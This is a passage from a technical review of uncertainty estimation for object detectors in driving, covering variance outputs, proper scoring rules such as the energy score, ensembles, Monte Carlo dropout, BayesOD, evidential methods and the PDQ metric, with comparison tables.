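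Some later designs also give the labelled box a spread, since people don't place edges perfectly. If the label has a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the detector is off by 10, the loss is lowest when the detector predicts a variance of 100 + 9 = 109. When the detector hits the labelled edge exactly, the best variance is 9, whereas plain NLL would keep falling as the variance shrank towards zero. This may explain why, according to Feng and colleagues' review, such designs train more stably.

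A simpler alternative to a variance output is to measure the spread of the overlapping boxes that NMS would otherwise delete. In Feng and colleagues' comparison on BDD100K, this gave a much worse average NLL for the boxes (2,422) than a detector with variance outputs (15). The overlapping boxes come from the same network and the same view of the car, so they can be close together and all be wrong. The variance outputs left mAP almost unchanged (28.5% against 28.6%) but reduced the frame rate from 22 to 15 images per second. That is a much larger slowdown than Choi and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because this detector also predicted variances for its class scores.

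### Errors that go together

Predicting a separate variance for each of a box's four coordinates treats their errors as independent, but they are often correlated. If a car's left edge is in plain view and a van hides its right edge, the error in the right edge might have a standard deviation of 20 pixels. Many detectors describe boxes by centre and width. Each pixel of error in the right edge shifts the centre by half a pixel and changes the width by one, so the standard deviations are 10 and 20 pixels and the two errors always occur together. If we ignore this correlation when converting back to edges, both edges get a standard deviation of 14 pixels, which is far too large for the visible edge and too small for the hidden one.

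A full covariance matrix also represents how the errors in a box's coordinates are correlated. For four coordinates it has ten distinct entries, four variances and six covariances. Harakeh and Waslander's detectors output the ten entries of a triangular matrix *L* and compute the covariance as *LL*ᵀ, which guarantees a valid covariance matrix. Predicting the covariances as well as the variances makes training harder, and Harakeh and Waslander could not get RetinaNet to converge with a full matrix and NLL. Feng and colleagues describe another option for lidar, which is to predict the uncertainty of the box's corners directly.

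A Gaussian's single peak can also be a problem. If a lidar detects only the back of a vehicle, the vehicle might be a 4.5-metre car or a 12-metre truck. If the two are equally likely, the best single Gaussian has a mean of 8.25 metres, which fits neither. A mixture of Gaussians can put one peak at each length. Meyer and colleagues used such mixtures for each box coordinate in a 2019 lidar detector. He and Wang combined mixtures with full covariance matrices in 2020, and Feng and colleagues report that this worked better than a single Gaussian or a mixture without covariances.

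### Lidar boxes and headings

Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues adapted PIXOR, a lidar detector that works on a bird's-eye view of the scene. They had it predict a variance for each of six outputs: two for the position on the ground, two for length and width, and the sine and cosine of the heading. They trained the box outputs with a squared-error loss for 45 passes through the data, then with NLL for another 100.

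The boxes kept improving, but from about the 65th training pass the calibration of the variances tended to get worse. This is a form of overfitting. A network that has partly memorized its training images makes smaller errors on them than on new ones, so the variances it learns from those errors are too small for new images.

One remedy is to add a loss that penalizes the difference between each predicted variance and the actual squared error. With this loss, the average calibration error fell from 0.159 to 0.115, and average precision on moderately difficult cars rose from 78.3% to 81.8%.

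Headings need special treatment, because an angle of 359° is only 2° away from 1° but a Gaussian treats them as 358° apart. The sine and cosine avoid the jump. Beemelmanns and colleagues instead replace the Gaussian with a von Mises distribution, which wraps around the circle. Its loss is

$$L_\theta = \log I_0(\kappa) + \kappa\,[1 - \cos(\hat\theta - \theta)]$$

where *θ̂* is the predicted heading and *θ* the true one. The network outputs the concentration *κ*, which is high when it is confident, and the Bessel function *I*₀ penalizes high values much as log *σ*² penalizes large variances.

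### Proper scoring rules and the energy score

NLL is an example of a scoring rule, a function *S*(*p*, *y*) that grades a predicted distribution *p* once the true value *y* is known. With lower scores being better, a rule is proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution *q*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,S(q,y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,S(p,y) \quad \text{for every } p$$

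A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. A detector trained on such a rule cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its error.

Some losses that look sensible fail this test. One is the absolute difference between the variance and the squared error, a version of the remedy used for the lidar detector. If the errors follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, this loss is smallest on average when the detector reports a standard deviation of 6.7 pixels. This is because the average absolute difference is lowest when the reported variance equals the median of the squared errors, which is well below their mean because a few errors are very large.

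Scoring rules can also be local or non-local. A local rule depends only on the predicted density at the true value, while a non-local rule also takes the rest of the distribution into account. NLL is local, so two predictions with the same density at the true edge get the same score, even if one puts the rest of its probability within 5 pixels of that edge and the other spreads it across the whole image.

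Harakeh and Waslander proposed training detectors with a non-local rule, the energy score. It requires *M* random boxes *z*₁, …, *z*_M from the predicted distribution. For a true box *z*,

$$ES = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert z_i - z\rVert \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert$$

The first term is the average distance from the sampled boxes to the true one. Minimising this term alone would collapse the distribution to a single point. The second term corrects this by subtracting half the average distance between the samples.

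With 1,000 samples, the double sum has a million terms for every object. The approximation that Harakeh and Waslander used compares each sample only with the next one, which leaves 999:

$$ES \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert z_i - z\rVert \;-\; \frac{1}{2(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}\lVert z_i - z_{i+1}\rVert$$

They found that this added very little computation to the training.

For a single edge with an error of 10 pixels, the energy score is 9.4 at a standard deviation of 1 pixel, 6.0 at 10 pixels and 23.8 at 100. Overstating the error tenfold therefore raises the score about five times as much as understating it tenfold, whereas NLL penalizes understatement more. Both rules are strictly proper for Gaussians, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough network they should lead to the same distribution. When the data or the network is limited, they differ in which mistakes they penalize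 more heavily.

### Which boxes the network trains on

Harakeh and Waslander compared the losses by adding covariance outputs to DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN and training each detector on COCO separately with NLL, the energy score and moment matching. Moment matching fits the mean to the true box and the covariance to the squared errors, much like the lidar remedy. Results varied very little across the five random seeds used for each configuration.

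| | NLL | Moment matching | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, mAP | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.0% |
| DETR, box calibration error | 0.0512 | 0.0091 | 0.0068 |
| RetinaNet, mAP | 35.1% | 36.3% | 36.0% |
| RetinaNet, box calibration error | 0.0242 | 0.0102 | 0.0059 |
| Faster R-CNN, mAP | 37.1% | 37.2% | 37.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, box calibration error | 0.0049 | 0.0112 | 0.0051 |

The energy score cut DETR's calibration error by 87% and raised its mAP by almost three points, but it made practically no difference with Faster R-CNN. Even the best DETR with covariance outputs stayed about two points below the 42% mAP of the ordinary DETR its training started from, so the covariance outputs, or the extra training that came with them, may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

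Harakeh and Waslander attribute the pattern to which boxes each detector uses in its box loss. DETR pairs every labelled object with exactly one of its 100 predictions, choosing the best overall set of pairs. Some objects are paired with a prediction that barely overlaps them, even late in training. Faster R-CNN computes the loss almost entirely on candidates that already overlap the object well, and RetinaNet lies in between.

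Badly placed boxes have large errors, and NLL penalizes large errors heavily when the predicted variance is small. A network that can't reliably distinguish these boxes from good ones can reduce these penalties by predicting a higher variance for every box. Harakeh and Waslander observed this with DETR and RetinaNet, where NLL produced wider distributions than the energy score for both accurate and inaccurate boxes. The more poorly overlapping boxes a detector trained on, the wider its distributions were and the more mAP it lost.

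This explanation fits the asymmetry of the two losses, but it relies on three detectors that also differ in other ways. Changing the pairing rule within a single detector would test it more directly.

Removing bad boxes from training is a poor solution because the network needs them to learn what a bad box looks like. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN train mostly on boxes with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9. Within that range, their predicted uncertainty fell as the boxes got better, as it should. Below 0.5 the relationship was reversed, so the worst boxes had less uncertainty than mediocre ones. DETR's uncertainty fell steadily as boxes improved over the whole IoU range.

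On boxes with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, the wide distributions of the DETR trained with NLL fitted slightly better than those of the DETR trained with the energy score. Harakeh and Waslander still recommend the energy score, because correct boxes are at least twice as common as these poorly placed ones. The choice is less clear for a vehicle, because a badly placed box may be the one that causes a crash.

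### Newer detectors, and a mixed result for the energy score

Beemelmanns and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on two 3D box detectors, one using six cameras and the other lidar. Both are DETR-style transformers, so NLL should have done badly if Harakeh and Waslander were right. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between how often the true value should fall within the stated range and how often it did. The first loss, the KL version, amounts to NLL.

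| | Camera, NLL | Camera, energy score | Lidar, NLL | Lidar, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4.4 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Size | 4.6 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Heading | 11.4 | 11.5 | 14.6 | 8.1 |

NLL was better on every measure with cameras, and the results with lidar were mixed. On artificially corrupted data, NLL was still better with cameras, while the energy score was slightly better on all three measures with lidar. The large advantage of the energy score in 2021 therefore does not hold for every transformer. The choice of loss had almost no effect on mAP, which suggests that training the variances did not change the boxes themselves. If so, NLL could not reduce accuracy as it did in the original DETR.

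Other recent work uses variances mainly to make boxes more accurate. *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian boxes to three DETR-based detectors. On COCO, mAP rose by 1.1 to 1.4 points for two of them and by 0.1 to 0.2 points for the third, which was already the strongest.

Chen and colleagues' uncertainty estimates are harder to interpret. The loss they added, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, compares the shapes of two distributions but not their locations. It pushes the predicted variances towards values that depend on the width and height of the labelled box, so it does not link them to the detector's error. Other parts of the training may do so indirectly, and the paper shows that better predictions tend to get lower uncertainty. But they do not test whether their 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the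 time.

Single-camera detectors have particular trouble estimating depth, because a small car nearby can look like a large one far away. MonoFlex, a 2021 detector, estimates depth in several ways and relies most on the estimates with the least uncertainty. *Difficulty-Aware Label-Guided Denoising for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) trains a detector to recover true boxes from deliberately distorted ones, and uses the predicted uncertainty to decide how strongly to distort each box.

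All these methods require changing the detector and retraining it. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) argues that this is impractical once a company has tuned and tested a detector to meet its safety requirements, because nobody may alter it after that. The paper argues for estimating the uncertainty of each box after training, without changing the model.

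### What the variances track

If the variances reflect noise in the sensor data, they should rise where each sensor has difficulty. Feng and colleagues tested this on cars in KITTI, a German driving dataset, with one camera detector and one lidar detector. They divided the uncertainty by the size of the box so that large boxes would not look uncertain just because of their size. These are the correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

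| | Box uncertainty and distance | Box uncertainty and occlusion | Class uncertainty and distance | Class uncertainty and occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Lidar | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The lidar detector's box uncertainty rises with distance, because distant cars return fewer laser pulses. The camera detector's rises with occlusion, because a van that hides part of a car also hides the edge the detector has to locate. Each detector learned its pattern solely from its own errors. Distance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the lidar detector's uncertainty, and occlusion for about 24% in the camera detector's.

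Much simpler methods can exploit the same patterns. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried a rule that makes the variance a linear function of distance, fitted separately for each class on held-out data. With cameras, the rule's average gap for the box centre was 2.4 points, compared with 4.4 for the variances learned with NLL. This comparison favours the rule, because the learned variances hadn't been adjusted on held-out data. Rescaling them for each class on the same data reduced their gap to 1.7. On corrupted data, the rule's gap rose to 7.4, while even the unadjusted network's was only 5.1. The rule uses only distance, so it can't account for snow covering the road, which is visible in the image.

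An unlabelled mattress contributes nothing to this training, because detectors compute the box loss only for candidates paired with a labelled object. If the detector later draws a box around a mattress and classifies it as a truck, it extrapolates the variance from its errors on trucks and other known objects. The loss does not require the variance to grow for unfamiliar objects, although Harakeh and Waslander found higher box uncertainty on average in images without any known objects.

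## How can a detector estimate what it has not learned?

Variance outputs carry little information about objects that the training images never showed. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty compare several networks that fit the training data about equally well. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer and can differ elsewhere. All of them would draw nearly the same box around a clearly visible car, but if the object were a mattress, one might return "truck" with a probability of 0.9, another "car" and a third no detection.

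Bayesian statistics describes the ideal version of this comparison. It replaces the network's single set of weights *W* with a probability distribution over all possible sets, given the training data *D*, and averages their predictions for an image *x*:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,W)\,p(W\mid D)\,dW$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights. Practical methods average over a handful of networks instead.

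### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a layer's values to zero at each step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, and showed that training with dropout approximates the Bayesian calculation. Monte Carlo dropout works as follows:

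1. Train the detector with dropout in some of its layers.
2. Run the same image through it several times with dropout still on. Each pass zeroes different values, so it amounts to using a slightly different network.
3. Average the class probabilities and measure how far the boxes differ.

Dropout usually takes 10 to 50 passes, according to Feng and colleagues. A deep ensemble instead consists of several networks of the same design, often five. Engineers train each network separately, with different random starting weights and a different order of training images, then run all of them on every image. Training, memory and running time grow in proportion to the number of networks. Dropout needs only one trained network, but its passes share most of their weights, so they may make the same mistakes.

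### Splitting the total variance

If each member of an ensemble also has variance outputs, its prediction for an edge is a Gaussian with mean *μ*ₜ and variance *σ*ₜ². Averaging *T* such Gaussians gives a distribution with variance

$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2}_{\text{average stated variance}}$$

where *μ̄* is the average of the means. The first term serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty and the second as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The same formula applies to dropout passes.

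Suppose five ensemble members place a car's left edge at pixels 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, each with a variance of 4. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. Adding the members' own variance of 4 gives a total variance of 6, or a standard deviation of 2.4 pixels. If the members had placed the edge at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, the average squared distance would be 200 and the total standard deviation 14.3 pixels, although each member would still predict a standard deviation of 2 pixels.

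Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, allows a similar split for class probabilities. If two members both give "truck" and "car" a probability of 0.5 each, each member's distribution has an entropy of 1 bit and so does their average, so none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. If one member gives "truck" 0.9 and "car" 0.1, and the other gives the reverse, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's distribution has only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits, known as the mutual information, come from disagreement.

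The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Feng and colleagues note that modelling only one kind can produce estimates that also reflect the other. Disagreement between detectors can't reveal a mistake they all share. Five detectors trained on the same images, in which a mattress is unlabelled, have all learned to treat it as background and may agree on that with high confidence.

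### Which boxes belong together?

An image classifier returns one list of class probabilities per pass, so averaging across passes is simple. A detector may return 12 boxes in the first pass and 14 in the second. The software has to work out which boxes refer to the same object before it can average them.

One approach lets every pass finish, including NMS, and then groups the surviving boxes. A common method goes through the boxes one by one, adds each to an existing group if it overlaps that group enough, and otherwise starts a new group. *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (Miller, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) compared combinations of three measures of overlap, two of class similarity and four ways of grouping, and found that a poor choice can make both the detections and the uncertainty estimates much worse.

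The overlap threshold also limits how much the boxes in a group can differ. Feng and colleagues required an IoU of 0.9. Two identical boxes 100 pixels wide have an IoU of 0.905 if one is shifted sideways by 5 pixels, and 0.887 if it is shifted by 6. Boxes that differ by more than the threshold allows tend to end up in separate groups, each of which looks nearly certain. Some methods also require the boxes in a group to have the same class. A mattress classified as a "truck" in three passes and a "car" in two then becomes two overlapping objects instead of one object of uncertain class.

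Some passes may miss an object. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a group's highest score by the share of members that found the object, so a top score of 0.8 from two members out of five becomes 0.32. This suppresses false alarms, but it could also push debris that few members detect below the score threshold.

The other approach merges before NMS. Anchors stay in the same place from pass to pass, so the software can average the outputs for each anchor and then run NMS once, without any matching. In Feng and colleagues' tests, an ensemble that merged before NMS was as accurate as one that merged afterwards, and it processed 6.1 images per second rather than 3.4. *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2021) combines two detectors with dropout and keeps the most confident box from each group instead of averaging the boxes' positions.

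### BayesOD: combining boxes that NMS would delete

NMS discards overlapping boxes even though each of them contains information about the object. Harakeh, Smart and Waslander (2019), in *BayesOD*, treat these boxes as separate measurements and combine them. If box *i* has mean *m*ᵢ and covariance *C*ᵢ, the combined box has

$$C=\Big(\sum_i C_i^{-1}\Big)^{-1},\qquad m=C\sum_i C_i^{-1}m_i$$

BayesOD combines an edge at pixel 100 with a standard deviation of 5 and one at pixel 112 with a standard deviation of 10 into a new edge at 102.4. Variance voting gives the same position, but BayesOD also calculates a standard deviation of 4.5 for the new edge. It also combines the class probabilities by sampling classes from each box and adding up the counts.

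The formula assumes that the boxes' errors are independent, but they are not, because the same network predicts every box from the same pixels. Ten boxes with a standard deviation of 10 combine into one with a standard deviation of 3.2, even if all ten are 10 pixels too far to the left. The formula also ignores disagreement between the boxes. If the second edge were at 160 instead of 112, the combined standard deviation would still be 4.5, whereas the ensemble formula would increase it.

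BayesOD's boxes were the best calibrated in Feng and colleagues' comparison, although we might expect it to be overconfident because it shrinks the variances. Harakeh and Waslander later observed that NLL training tends to make RetinaNet's variances too large, so shrinking them may correct an existing error.

### A comparison on one detector

Feng and colleagues built all these methods on the same RetinaNet and trained it on 70,000 images from BDD100K. They used ensembles of five networks and ten dropout passes, with a dropout rate of 0.1 because higher rates reduced mAP by up to 10%. They call training variance outputs with NLL "loss attenuation". PDQ, the score that Hall and colleagues proposed for probabilistic detectors, rewards accurate class and box probabilities and penalizes misses and false alarms.

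| | mAP | PDQ | Box NLL (lower is better) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RetinaNet | 28.6% | – | – | 22.0 |
| Loss attenuation | 28.5% | 33.3% | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| BayesOD | 28.7% | 36.6% | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| Loss attenuation + dropout | 27.5% | 32.3% | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| BayesOD + dropout | 27.6% | 36.0% | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| Ensemble, merged before NMS | 29.2% | 33.2% | 15.2 | 6.1 |
| Ensemble, merged after NMS | 29.2% | 32.5% | 15.2 | 3.4 |
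| Dropout without variance outputs | 28.1% | 18.2% | 2,806.5 | 2.5 |

Adding dropout to loss attenuation slowed the detector almost sixfold, from 15 images per second to 2.6. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels about 11 metres between images at the slower rate, compared with about 2 metres at the faster one. Dropout also lowered mAP by a point and did not improve the uncertainty estimates. The ensembles were slightly more accurate than a single network, but their box NLL was practically the same.

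In the last row, disagreement is the only source of box uncertainty. An edge that is 7 pixels off with a stated standard deviation of 0.1 pixels adds about 2,450 to the NLL, so a score of 2,806 suggests that some boxes had far too little variance. Feng and colleagues explain that NMS leaves few boxes to compare, which makes the calculated variance unreliable. The strict overlap threshold probably contributed.

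Feng and colleagues also compared the methods on cars and people under dataset shift. On KITTI, the ensembles reached an mAP of 39.5%, compared with 37.1% for the ordinary detector, but loss attenuation alone reached 39.2%. On Lyft, a dataset from Palo Alto, the ordinary detector's mAP fell to 5.3%, and no other method did better than about 6%.

Some of that collapse may come from the labels. Lyft supplies only three-dimensional boxes, which Feng and colleagues projected onto the images, whereas people drew the BDD100K boxes directly on the images. The images also differ greatly, with about 60% of Lyft's pixels close to pure white.

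On Lyft, mAP fell sharply, but the box scores of most methods barely changed. These scores covered only detections whose IoU with a labelled object was at least 0.7, so they reflect only the few cars and people that the detector still located well.

### Does sampling repay its cost?

Feng and colleagues conclude that the improvement from sampling does not justify the extra computation. They attribute this to the 70,000 training images, which they say leave little epistemic uncertainty to find. That is plausible for cars and people on roads like those in BDD100K, but if it is true, we can learn little from the experiment about how the methods behave when epistemic uncertainty is high.

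A box around a mattress would not affect the NLL or the calibration scores, because it matches no labelled object. PDQ would count it as a false alarm, with the same penalty however certain the detector was. These scores therefore can't reward a detector for being unsure about an unknown object.

One of Feng and colleagues' measures, the minimum uncertainty error, could show a benefit from estimating what a detector has not learned. It is the lowest error rate achievable when a threshold on uncertainty separates correct detections from false ones, and guessing gives 50%. For box uncertainty, only BayesOD got substantially below 48%, and the ensembles did no better than a single network with variance outputs. This is the best evidence for Feng and colleagues' conclusion, because it covers detections for which a warning would be useful. But false detections on BDD100K include misplaced boxes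 on ordinary cars, so the result does not show how the methods treated unfamiliar objects in particular.

The case against dropout is fairly strong, since it was slower and less accurate than the ensembles. The case against ensembles is weaker, because they might still help with objects that the test did not isolate. But there is less reason to expect this from an ensemble of detectors than from one of image classifiers. Each classifier has to choose one of its classes even for a strange image, so their answers can differ, whereas the detectors can all return no box.

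### Making sampling faster

Dropout is slow mostly because it repeats the whole network for each sample. *Stochastic-YOLO* (Azevedo, de Jong and colleagues, 2020) applies dropout only near the end of YOLOv3. The network computes its features once, stores them and repeats only the last few layers, so ten samples take little longer than one ordinary pass. But every sample then uses the same features. If the earlier layers turn a mattress into features that look like a truck's, dropout in the last layers may not reveal the error.

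Yang and colleagues found a similar shortcut for DETR, which makes each prediction from a learned vector called a query. Group DETR, a training method from 2023, speeds up learning by training several separate groups of queries, then discards all but one after training. Their method, GroupEnsemble, keeps five groups and runs them in parallel without sharing information between them. Each group returns a full set of boxes, and GroupEnsemble merges the sets.

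The table gives results on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, and on the same kind of scenes with heavy artificial fog. The times cover only the decoder, the part of the network that turns image features into predictions.

| | PDQ, clear | PDQ, fog | mAP, clear | mAP, fog | Decoder time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 9.4% | 9.5% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 10.7 ms |
| Dropout, run in parallel | 18.9% | 17.7% | 38.5% | 26.4% | 18.4 ms |
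| Deep ensemble | 19.3% | 17.5% | 38.8% | 26.4% | 53.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8% | 17.2% | 38.7% | 26.2% | 18.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble + dropout | 21.4% | 19.1% | 39.2% | 26.6% | 18.4 ms |

The combination of query groups and dropout scored higher on PDQ than the deep ensemble and took about a third as long. It added less than 1% to the detector's size, while the ensemble more than doubled that size, even though its five members shared the first part of the network. Speed is therefore a weaker objection to sampling than it was in 2020, at least for detectors of this type.

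It is less clear whether the estimates are worth having, because the ordinary detector in this comparison gives no box uncertainty, which PDQ penalizes heavily. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that a detector with variance outputs might have closed much of the gap without sampling, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

Another method skips whole blocks of layers at random instead of zeroing individual values. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) tests it on three detectors. With YOLOv8x, its mAP on COCO was 49.6%, compared with 50.5% for dropout, but it reduced the average gap between confidence and correctness from 0.060 to 0.035.

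They also tested the detectors on COCO-O, whose images range from bad weather to cartoons, sketches and tattoos. On stranger images, mAP was much lower but the entropy of the class probabilities was only slightly higher, with every sampling method. This is evidence against relying on class entropy to show how badly a detector is failing, although the images are not of driving scenes.

### Evidential outputs

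Single-pass methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty without any sampling. In evidential deep learning, the network outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ ≥ 0 for each of *K* classes instead of a probability. The probabilities and the uncertainty *u* follow from

$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

With seven classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of 1/7 and *u* is 1. With 63 units of evidence for "truck", its probability is 0.91 and *u* is 0.1. If the 63 units are split equally between "truck" and "car", each has a probability of 0.46, but *u* is still 0.1. The method can distinguish a lack of evidence from strong but conflicting evidence. Ideally, a mattress would produce almost no evidence for any class.

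*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) describes *u*-type estimates as epistemic, but the training loss gives reason to doubt this. For an image whose true class is *k*, a common version of the loss is *ψ*(*S*) − *ψ*(*α*ₖ), where *ψ* is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. This loss keeps falling as the evidence for the right class grows, whether the training set contains ten similar trucks or ten thousand. A separate penalty reduces the evidence for wrong classes. The amount of evidence therefore depends partly on this penalty's weight and the length of training, and isn't a count of the relevant data the network was trained on.

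Defenders of the measure can reply that it may still work in practice, if unfamiliar inputs happen to produce little evidence. *Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent results. YOLOv8 already divides the possible positions of each box edge into 16 bins and gives each bin a probability, so the researchers had it output evidence for each bin instead. They trained the detector on KITTI and also tested it on nuScenes and on MUSES, which contains a lot of bad weather.

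The next table shows how often a false detection had higher box uncertainty than a correct one. Guessing would give 50%. Entropy here measures the spread of the bin probabilities.

| | KITTI | MUSES | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv8, entropy | 79.1% | 82.8% | 88.5% |
| Ev-YOLO, entropy | 94.4% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Ev-YOLO, evidential uncertainty *u* | 93.1% | 95.3% | 93.5% |

This is a large improvement, but it came with a drop in mAP on KITTI from 91.0% to 86.3% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. However, plain entropy, which does not separate a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence, did slightly better than *u* on all three datasets, so the benefit may come more from the new training loss than from measuring epistemic uncertainty.

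Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues also found that the uncertainty rose when they added noise to the images. Noise is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, so this result does not settle the dispute, and they leave separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty to future work. They did not measure running times. The scores also cover only objects that the detector reported, and its mAP on MUSES was just 6.7%, about the same as that of the ordinary YOLOv8.

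*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* reports that Durasov and colleagues found standard evidential losses unsuitable for object detection, because background regions vastly outnumber objects and make the network underconfident about real ones. Ev-YOLO gives each class separate evidence for and against it. A network that has learned to treat mattresses as background could produce strong evidence against all seven road-user classes, and its class uncertainty would then be low.

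### Error propagation, gradients and feature density

Error propagation replaces repeated dropout passes with a calculation. It treats dropout as noise with a known variance and computes how each later layer changes that variance. If a layer doubles a value, for example, it quadruples the variance. Feng and colleagues described this method as promising for detectors because it needs only one pass. But since it approximates dropout, we can expect it to miss the same mistakes that dropout misses.

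Gradient-based scores measure how much the network would change if it were trained with its own prediction as the correct label. In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021), Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues calculate the training loss for one predicted box, using only the overlapping candidates of the same class, and then the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. A large gradient suggests that the prediction is uncertain. A second, smaller model learns to predict from these gradients whether a detection is correct. On COCO, KITTI and a third dataset, this method separated correct from false detections better than the detector's own score or dropout did.

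The method needs about as much computation as dropout and repeats the calculation for each box. It may also add less information than it seems to. With the loss −log *p*, the gradient at the output for the predicted class has size 1 − *p*, so a mattress and a real truck give the same value if both are labelled "truck" with probability 0.9. Only the gradients for the weights can differ, because they also depend on the features. Riedlinger and colleagues mention a survey of image classifiers in which gradient scores correlated strongly with ordinary class entropy.

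Feature-density methods use the detector's internal features rather than its output. After training, engineers fit a distribution, such as a mixture of Gaussians, to the feature vectors of known objects. A new object whose features lie in a low-density region counts as unfamiliar, even if the detector confidently labels it "truck". This is the closest to a direct test of whether the training data contained anything similar, and it adds little computation. It fails if the network gives an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, features similar to a truck's, which can happen because nothing in its training required it to tell the two apart.

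### Single-pass methods against sampling

*Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection* (Hofstätter, 2025) compared an evidential detector with sampling on YOLO11n, a small model suited to cheap hardware. All the detectors were trained on Cityscapes. The table gives averages over four test sets (artificial fog, artificial rain, BDD100K and nuImages), except for the CPU speeds, which come from the artificial rain images alone. "Separation" is again how often a false detection was more uncertain than a correct one, now using class uncertainty. The ordinary detector's uncertainty comes directly from its class scores.

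| | mAP | Separation | Images per second, GPU | Images per second, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 27.8% | 90.1% | 715 | 21.0 |
| Ensemble of three output heads | 26.4% | 82.7% | 518 | 16.2 |
| Dropout, 15 passes | 27.3% | 82.4% | 213 | 6.8 |
| Evidential | 27.8% | 89.7% | 718 | 19.0 |

The evidential detector was nearly as fast as the ordinary one and almost as good at flagging its own errors, while both sampling methods were slower and clearly worse. With training on KITTI instead, the ordinary and evidential detectors were well ahead on separation. The ensemble's three heads shared the rest of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how five separately trained detectors would perform.

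An ordinary class score therefore seems hard to improve on as a warning of false detections when familiar road users appear in new weather or a new city. Hofstätter cautions that the test may mainly involve aleatoric uncertainty, since it changed the weather and location but added no new classes.

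## How are probabilistic detections scored?

A score for probabilistic detectors should improve when their uncertainty estimates become more accurate, but mean average precision (mAP) does not. Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide, and four detectors place their box 10 pixels too far to the right. One outputs no uncertainty, and the others output standard deviations of 2.5, 10 and 40 pixels for the left and right edges. Every box has an IoU of 0.82 with the true one, so the detectors get the same mAP, although only the one that outputs 10 pixels gives the planner a realistic estimate of the error.

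Feng and colleagues found that most papers on probabilistic detection used mAP as their only measure. In their own comparison, detectors with nearly the same mAP differed greatly in box NLL.

False alarms can also leave mAP unchanged. Hall and colleagues simulated a detector that reports one object repeatedly, each time with a perfect box and full confidence, and its mAP stayed at 100% however many duplicates they added.

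### Probability-based detection quality

Hall and colleagues proposed probability-based detection quality (PDQ) to fill this gap. It starts from *P*(*x*), the probability that pixel *x* lies inside the predicted box, which follows from the distributions of the two corners. Two losses compare these probabilities with the true object:

$$L_{FG}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\log P(x),\qquad L_{BG}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in V}\log\big(1-P(x)\big)$$

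*S* is the set of pixels that belong to the object, and |*S*| is the number of pixels in that set. The foreground loss *L*_FG grows when the detector gives these pixels a low probability. *V* is the set of pixels outside the true box that the detector gives a nonzero probability, and the background loss *L*_BG grows when that probability is high. Pixels inside the true box but off the object, such as the road visible beneath a car, don't count towards either loss, because even a perfect box has to include them.

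The spatial quality is

$$Q_S=e^{-(L_{FG}+L_{BG})}$$

which is 1 for a perfect, certain box and approaches 0 as the losses grow. If we assume that the car fills its box and that the top and bottom edges are exactly right, the four detectors score as follows.

| Stated standard deviation | Spatial quality |
|---|---|
| None (plain box) | 0.002 |
| 2.5 pixels | 0.41 |
| 10 pixels | 0.70 |
| 40 pixels | 0.45 |

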